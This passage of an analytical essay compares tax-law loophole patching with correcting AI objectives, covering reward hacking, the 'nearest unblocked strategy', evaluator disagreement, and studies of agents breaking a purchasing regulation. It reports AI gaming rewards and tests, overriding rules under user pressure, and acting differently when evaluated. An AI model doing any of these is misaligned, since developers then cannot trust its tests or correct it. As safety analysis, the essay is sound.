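False alarms are also a bigger problem for drafters than for promoters. A promoter may be able to sell a scheme that is only arguable, but a legislature that patched every arguable scheme would make the law much more complex and raise little revenue. An authority that published its list of gaps before closing them would also show promoters which ones to exploit. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their strategies to researchers at the IRS but released only five to the public.

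## How far the comparison with machine objectives holds

Developers of AI systems also write flawed rules, such as the reward function that scores a system's behaviour in reinforcement learning. A developer who catches a system exploiting these flaws, known as reward hacking, can add a penalty for that behaviour, much as a legislature closes a loophole. Some argue that this won't be enough.

1. A written objective is a proxy for what its author wants.
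2. A capable optimiser searches for gaps between the proxy and the purpose.
3. A patch removes one route, but not the incentive to find another.
4. In law, patching of this kind has not finished the job.
5. So correcting a machine's objective one fault at a time probably won't finish the job either.

AI safety writers call the rerouted plan the "nearest unblocked strategy".

| Law | AI development |
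|---|---|
| Statute | Reward function |
| Taxpayer and adviser | Optimiser: the training process and the model it produces |
| Patch | Added penalty |
| Court | Evaluator, either a person or another model |
| GAAR | Instruction to respect the developer's intent |

The parallel between taxpayer and optimiser is the weakest. People want money whether or not parliament has written a tax statute, whereas a reward function helps shape the aims of the model trained on it. Instructions given to a trained model are closer to a statute in this respect, because training has already shaped the model's aims.

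### Testing the premises

The claim that objectives are proxies is the safest of the four. The exceptions are closed systems such as chess, where the rules define winning completely. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) imagines a client who asks an AI adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement. Suppose one plan gives her $1 million for certain and another gives her a 5 percent chance of $30 million and otherwise nothing. The second has an expected value of $1.5 million, so the adviser chooses it, although it will probably leave her with nothing. In Nay's story, the designers then tell the adviser to maximise the chance of a comfortable minimum. It builds up assets that are worth enough on paper, but she can't sell them without collapsing their price.

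Optimisers do search for gaps, although the search may happen in training rather than in the model's reasoning. Nay describes how researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, using the judgments of people who watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. Training reinforced whatever the evaluators approved, which explains the behaviour without assuming that the robot meant to deceive anyone. The model in SocioHack likewise found loopholes that nobody had told it to look for.

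Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2022 that more capable agents often scored higher on a flawed reward while doing worse at what the designers wanted. But more capable models are also better at working out what people mean.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, says that a patch should lead to a new route if the system chooses actions by their results, there are too many similar actions to list, and its objective leaves out some of what people value. In noughts and crosses, a designer can forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square is almost the centre, but designers can rarely be sure of this kind of thing in real tasks.

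Suppose a customer service model earns one point for each complaint it closes. Solving a complaint takes ten minutes, so the model can earn 6 points an hour by solving them. Closing a complaint unread takes one minute, which earns 60 points an hour. The developer adds a large penalty for closing a complaint without a reply. The model can now send a stock reply, which takes two minutes and earns 30 points an hour, five times as much as solving the problem. The patch ends the cheating only if every remaining shortcut takes longer than ten minutes. As with Ecuador's companies, the result depends on how difficult the next-best option is.

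Developers can also aim for a broader correction. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers how a system might learn more general patches from specific ones. Training also sometimes generalises in unplanned ways, good or bad. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of training a model always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, which might teach it that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A patch to a tax statute seldom changes a taxpayer's character in this way.

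The legal record only partly supports the last premise. New schemes kept appearing in Britain, but the estimated losses from avoidance fell sharply. The history of tax law is therefore good evidence that patching never ends, but weaker evidence that it doesn't help. *Nearest unblocked strategy* warns that people obeying the law are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, and uses the comparison only to show that the pattern can occur in practice.

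### Objectives as incomplete contracts

In 2018, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions with employment contracts instead of statutes. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and courts can't verify everything.

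Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot has no reason to avoid it, because the reward function doesn't include vases. A human worker whose contract didn't mention vases either would walk around it. The worker knows that the job includes not breaking the employer's property, and a court would probably agree. Law and custom fill the gaps in the contract, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that researchers study how to build AI that can fill gaps in a similar way.

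Comparing machine objectives to contracts makes the problem look more cooperative than comparing them to tax law does. A general anti-avoidance rule restrains people who would rather not pay tax, while an implied contract term guides people who mostly want to do the job. Which comparison fits a given AI system depends on what training has led it to aim at, which the developer may not know.

Nay suggests that legal standards could supply much of the missing context. If the client adds "serve as a fiduciary to me", the adviser can draw on many court decisions about how people managing someone else's money should behave. Nay's longer *Law Informs Code* (2023) treats law more generally as a way to communicate people's goals as well as deter bad conduct.

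He also argues that AI reverses Kaplow's comparison of costs. For people, a standard takes little work to write but a lot to apply. A model needs a lot of training to learn a standard, but applying it to another case then takes little further work. The argument leaves out the work of checking whether the model applied the standard correctly.

Nay built thousands of questions from American court opinions to test whether models understood fiduciary duty. OpenAI's newest model at the time answered 78 percent correctly, compared with 27 percent for a model from 2020. Much stronger models have appeared since, so understanding the standard is probably no longer the main obstacle. A model, like a human adviser, can know what a fiduciary should do and still not do it.

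### Who interprets the principles?

Anthropic's constitution gives broad guidance, explains the reasons for it, and adds a few firm rules. Askell and colleagues generally prefer to cultivate judgment, because rules written in advance don't cover every situation. They favour firm rules where errors would be so severe that predictability is essential, where the model's judgment may not be robust, or where people would be encouraged to manipulate the model if it had no firm commitment. One such rule forbids giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack, as Fortune (2026) reports.

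Askell and colleagues ask the model to follow its best interpretation of the document's spirit where the document is unclear or contradictory. They apply the same idea to users' requests. If a programmer asks the model to edit code so that its tests don't fail, and the model can't find a general solution, it should say so rather than write code that recognises the tests and passes only those. Such code would meet the wording of the request, much as cutting the rent by $1,000 a year met the wording of the lease standard.

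Under a GAAR, an independent court decides afterwards what the legislature intended, whereas a model following the constitution has to interpret the document itself while it acts. In the training method called constitutional AI, a model also judges which of two responses better fits a written principle.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested how consistently models make such judgments. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and asked five open models whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For a rule requiring responses to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations.

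Counting a conversation as a disagreement when only one of five models dissents sets a low threshold. If each model independently departed from the common reading in only 13 percent of cases, about half the conversations would contain a dissent. Still, a developer who used just one of these models as the evaluator would train on that model's reading without noticing that others were possible.

He et al. tried two remedies borrowed from law. Telling the models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose, usually reduced disagreement on the five rules that had divided the models most. They also had software redraft five rules, using one model that followed 12 different methods of interpretation. They measured disagreement on a scale from 0 (all 12 readings agree) to 1 (the readings split evenly).

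| Original rule | Redrafted rule | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |

The redrafted rule on torture shows why agreement isn't enough. Under the original wording, it's unclear whether a response about cooking "opposes" torture. The new wording removes that doubt partly by dropping the duty to oppose anything, so the response easily complies. Most people who checked the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. They also point out that AI training has nothing comparable to appeals, precedents or a published legislative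 history. In *Deans Knight*, the provision's history helped the court work out what Parliament had wanted.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, presents a dilemma for proposals to make AI systems obey the law. A system that follows the letter of the law will look for the nearest unblocked strategy. One that follows its spirit has to understand the values behind the law, which brings back the problem of giving machines human values. The dilemma is real but somewhat overstated, because finding the purpose of one provision doesn't require a complete account of human values. Justice Rowe needed to know why Parliament restricted the use of old losses, but didn't have to resolve most moral questions to do so. Making a system act on the purpose once it has found it is harder.

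### Penalties and internal acceptance

Law relies on penalties when people understand a rule but don't want to follow it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, doubts that penalties would work on advanced AI agents, for three reasons. Developers may not want to build in sanctions that cost them business. People may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are. An agent's motives may also differ so much from a person's that the threat of a penalty has no effect.

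Kolt considers an alternative from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought a working legal system needs people who take an "internal point of view", meaning that they judge their own conduct by the law whether or not anyone would punish them. An AI agent with this attitude might respect a law's purpose without supervision. Kolt calls producing such an agent "a tall order", because it is hard to tell real acceptance from behaviour that merely passes the test. McBarnet reached a similar conclusion about taxpayers, although governments can't retrain taxpayers the way developers can retrain AI agents.

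Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how 12 models respond to penalties and wording. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant, was told to care about cost and delivery time, and had to choose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and delivered more slowly. The prompt mentioned a state regulation on purchases above $1,000, and its wording ranged from a command to use certified suppliers to a statement that doing so was optional. The researchers also varied what the prompt said about enforcement and ran each combination 25 times.

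In the small-fine version, an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the same as the extra cost of complying. If the chance of an audit were 10 percent, breaking the rule would save $2,400 and carry an expected fine of $240. The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified supplier.

| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned |
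|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the command every time when the prompt mentioned no fine, about a third of the time when it mentioned a small one, and every time when it mentioned a large one. A model that only compared costs would have obeyed least when no fine was mentioned. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with a study of day-care centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. But the small-fine prompt also disclosed that enforcement was weak, so the models may have responded to that rather than to the fine. Five of the 12 models still obeyed the command every time.

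Across all wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5 percent for the worst model to 89.5 percent for the best. These averages overstate the models' lawlessness because they include prompts that described certified suppliers as optional. The effects of social pressure are more worrying. When an employee pleaded a deadline, no model complied more than 9 percent of the time with neutral wording and a small fine. Certified suppliers needed at least a week to deliver, so the employee's request conflicted with the regulation. Adding an instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user wanted, restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash.

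Some models complied more often when the prompt mentioned that another company had been fined. With the same wording and small fine, Grok's compliance rose from 8 to 92 percent.

The models mostly broke the regulation without looking for a way around its wording, so the experiment is better evidence about penalties than about loopholes. In 96 percent of violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation, which would help a human reviewer. The experiment covered only one kind of purchase and left out the leading developers' strongest models. Still, it supports Kolt's doubt about deterrence, since the same penalty affected some models but not others, and sometimes led to more violations.

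### Greater capability and irreversible harm

Tax law can act late and still work. A court ruled 12 years after UBS's bonus scheme began that employees owed tax on the bonuses, and Deans Knight lost its deductions 15 years after its deal. The courts had time to examine what had happened, and the government could still recover the money. Penalties worked on firms such as KPMG because they had assets and reputations to lose. The government could also tolerate some avoidance, because a scheme that survived did little harm beyond the lost revenue.

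Whether a developer can tolerate leakage depends on the kind of harm. Suppose an AI system makes a billion decisions a year, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing serious harm. If each harm costs $1 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year, which an insurer could cover. The chance of at least one harm in a year is about 63 percent. If the harm is irreversible, the developer has to worry about that chance and can't rely on later compensation or a better patch, even if the system is no more capable than a taxpayer.

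Developers have tools that no tax authority has. Before releasing a model, they can put it in the same situation thousands of times, changing one word each time. They can examine its internal workings, although they understand these only partly. They can also retrain it, and a single correction then reaches every copy. But the copies also share any flaw, so thousands of AI agents built on the same model may all find the same gap at once, whereas human advisers need time to sell a scheme to new clients.

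Testing AI systems before use matters most when harm is irreversible, but the tests could become less reliable as the systems become more capable. Kolt notes that models often recognise when someone is evaluating them and behave differently, and that superintelligent agents might break laws in ways people can't detect. Hernandez Delgado calls the resulting risk "performative compliance". Some foreign banks similarly cut their lending just before the quarter-end reporting date. Varying the tests and continuing to monitor AI systems after release should help, as reporting daily averages does for banks, but only if evaluators can recognise a violation.

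Retraining also depends on the developer keeping control. Askell and colleagues give this as a reason to put human oversight above the model's other priorities for now. Training is imperfect, so a model may have flawed values without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and correct them. They write that humanity doesn't have to get everything right but does have to avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". A tax authority can patch a loophole without taxpayers' agreement, but a developer may need a very capable system not to resist retraining.

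Being able to change what a system aims at is the one advantage that could grow as the system becomes more capable. Greater capability helps a system that accepts the purpose of its instructions to recognise what the developer would have wanted in an unforeseen case, but it also helps a system that doesn't accept that purpose to find gaps and pass tests. Kolt considers it an open question whether researchers can reliably produce systems that accept the purpose of their instructions.

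Until they can, developers can limit what a system is able to do. *Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends letting an AI system choose only from kinds of action that people have approved, instead of allowing everything they haven't banned. Few legislatures could require approval for every kind of transaction without stopping ordinary business. A developer can restrict a single system to approved actions, but this makes the system less useful, and the developer still has to make sure that those actions are not harmful in combination.
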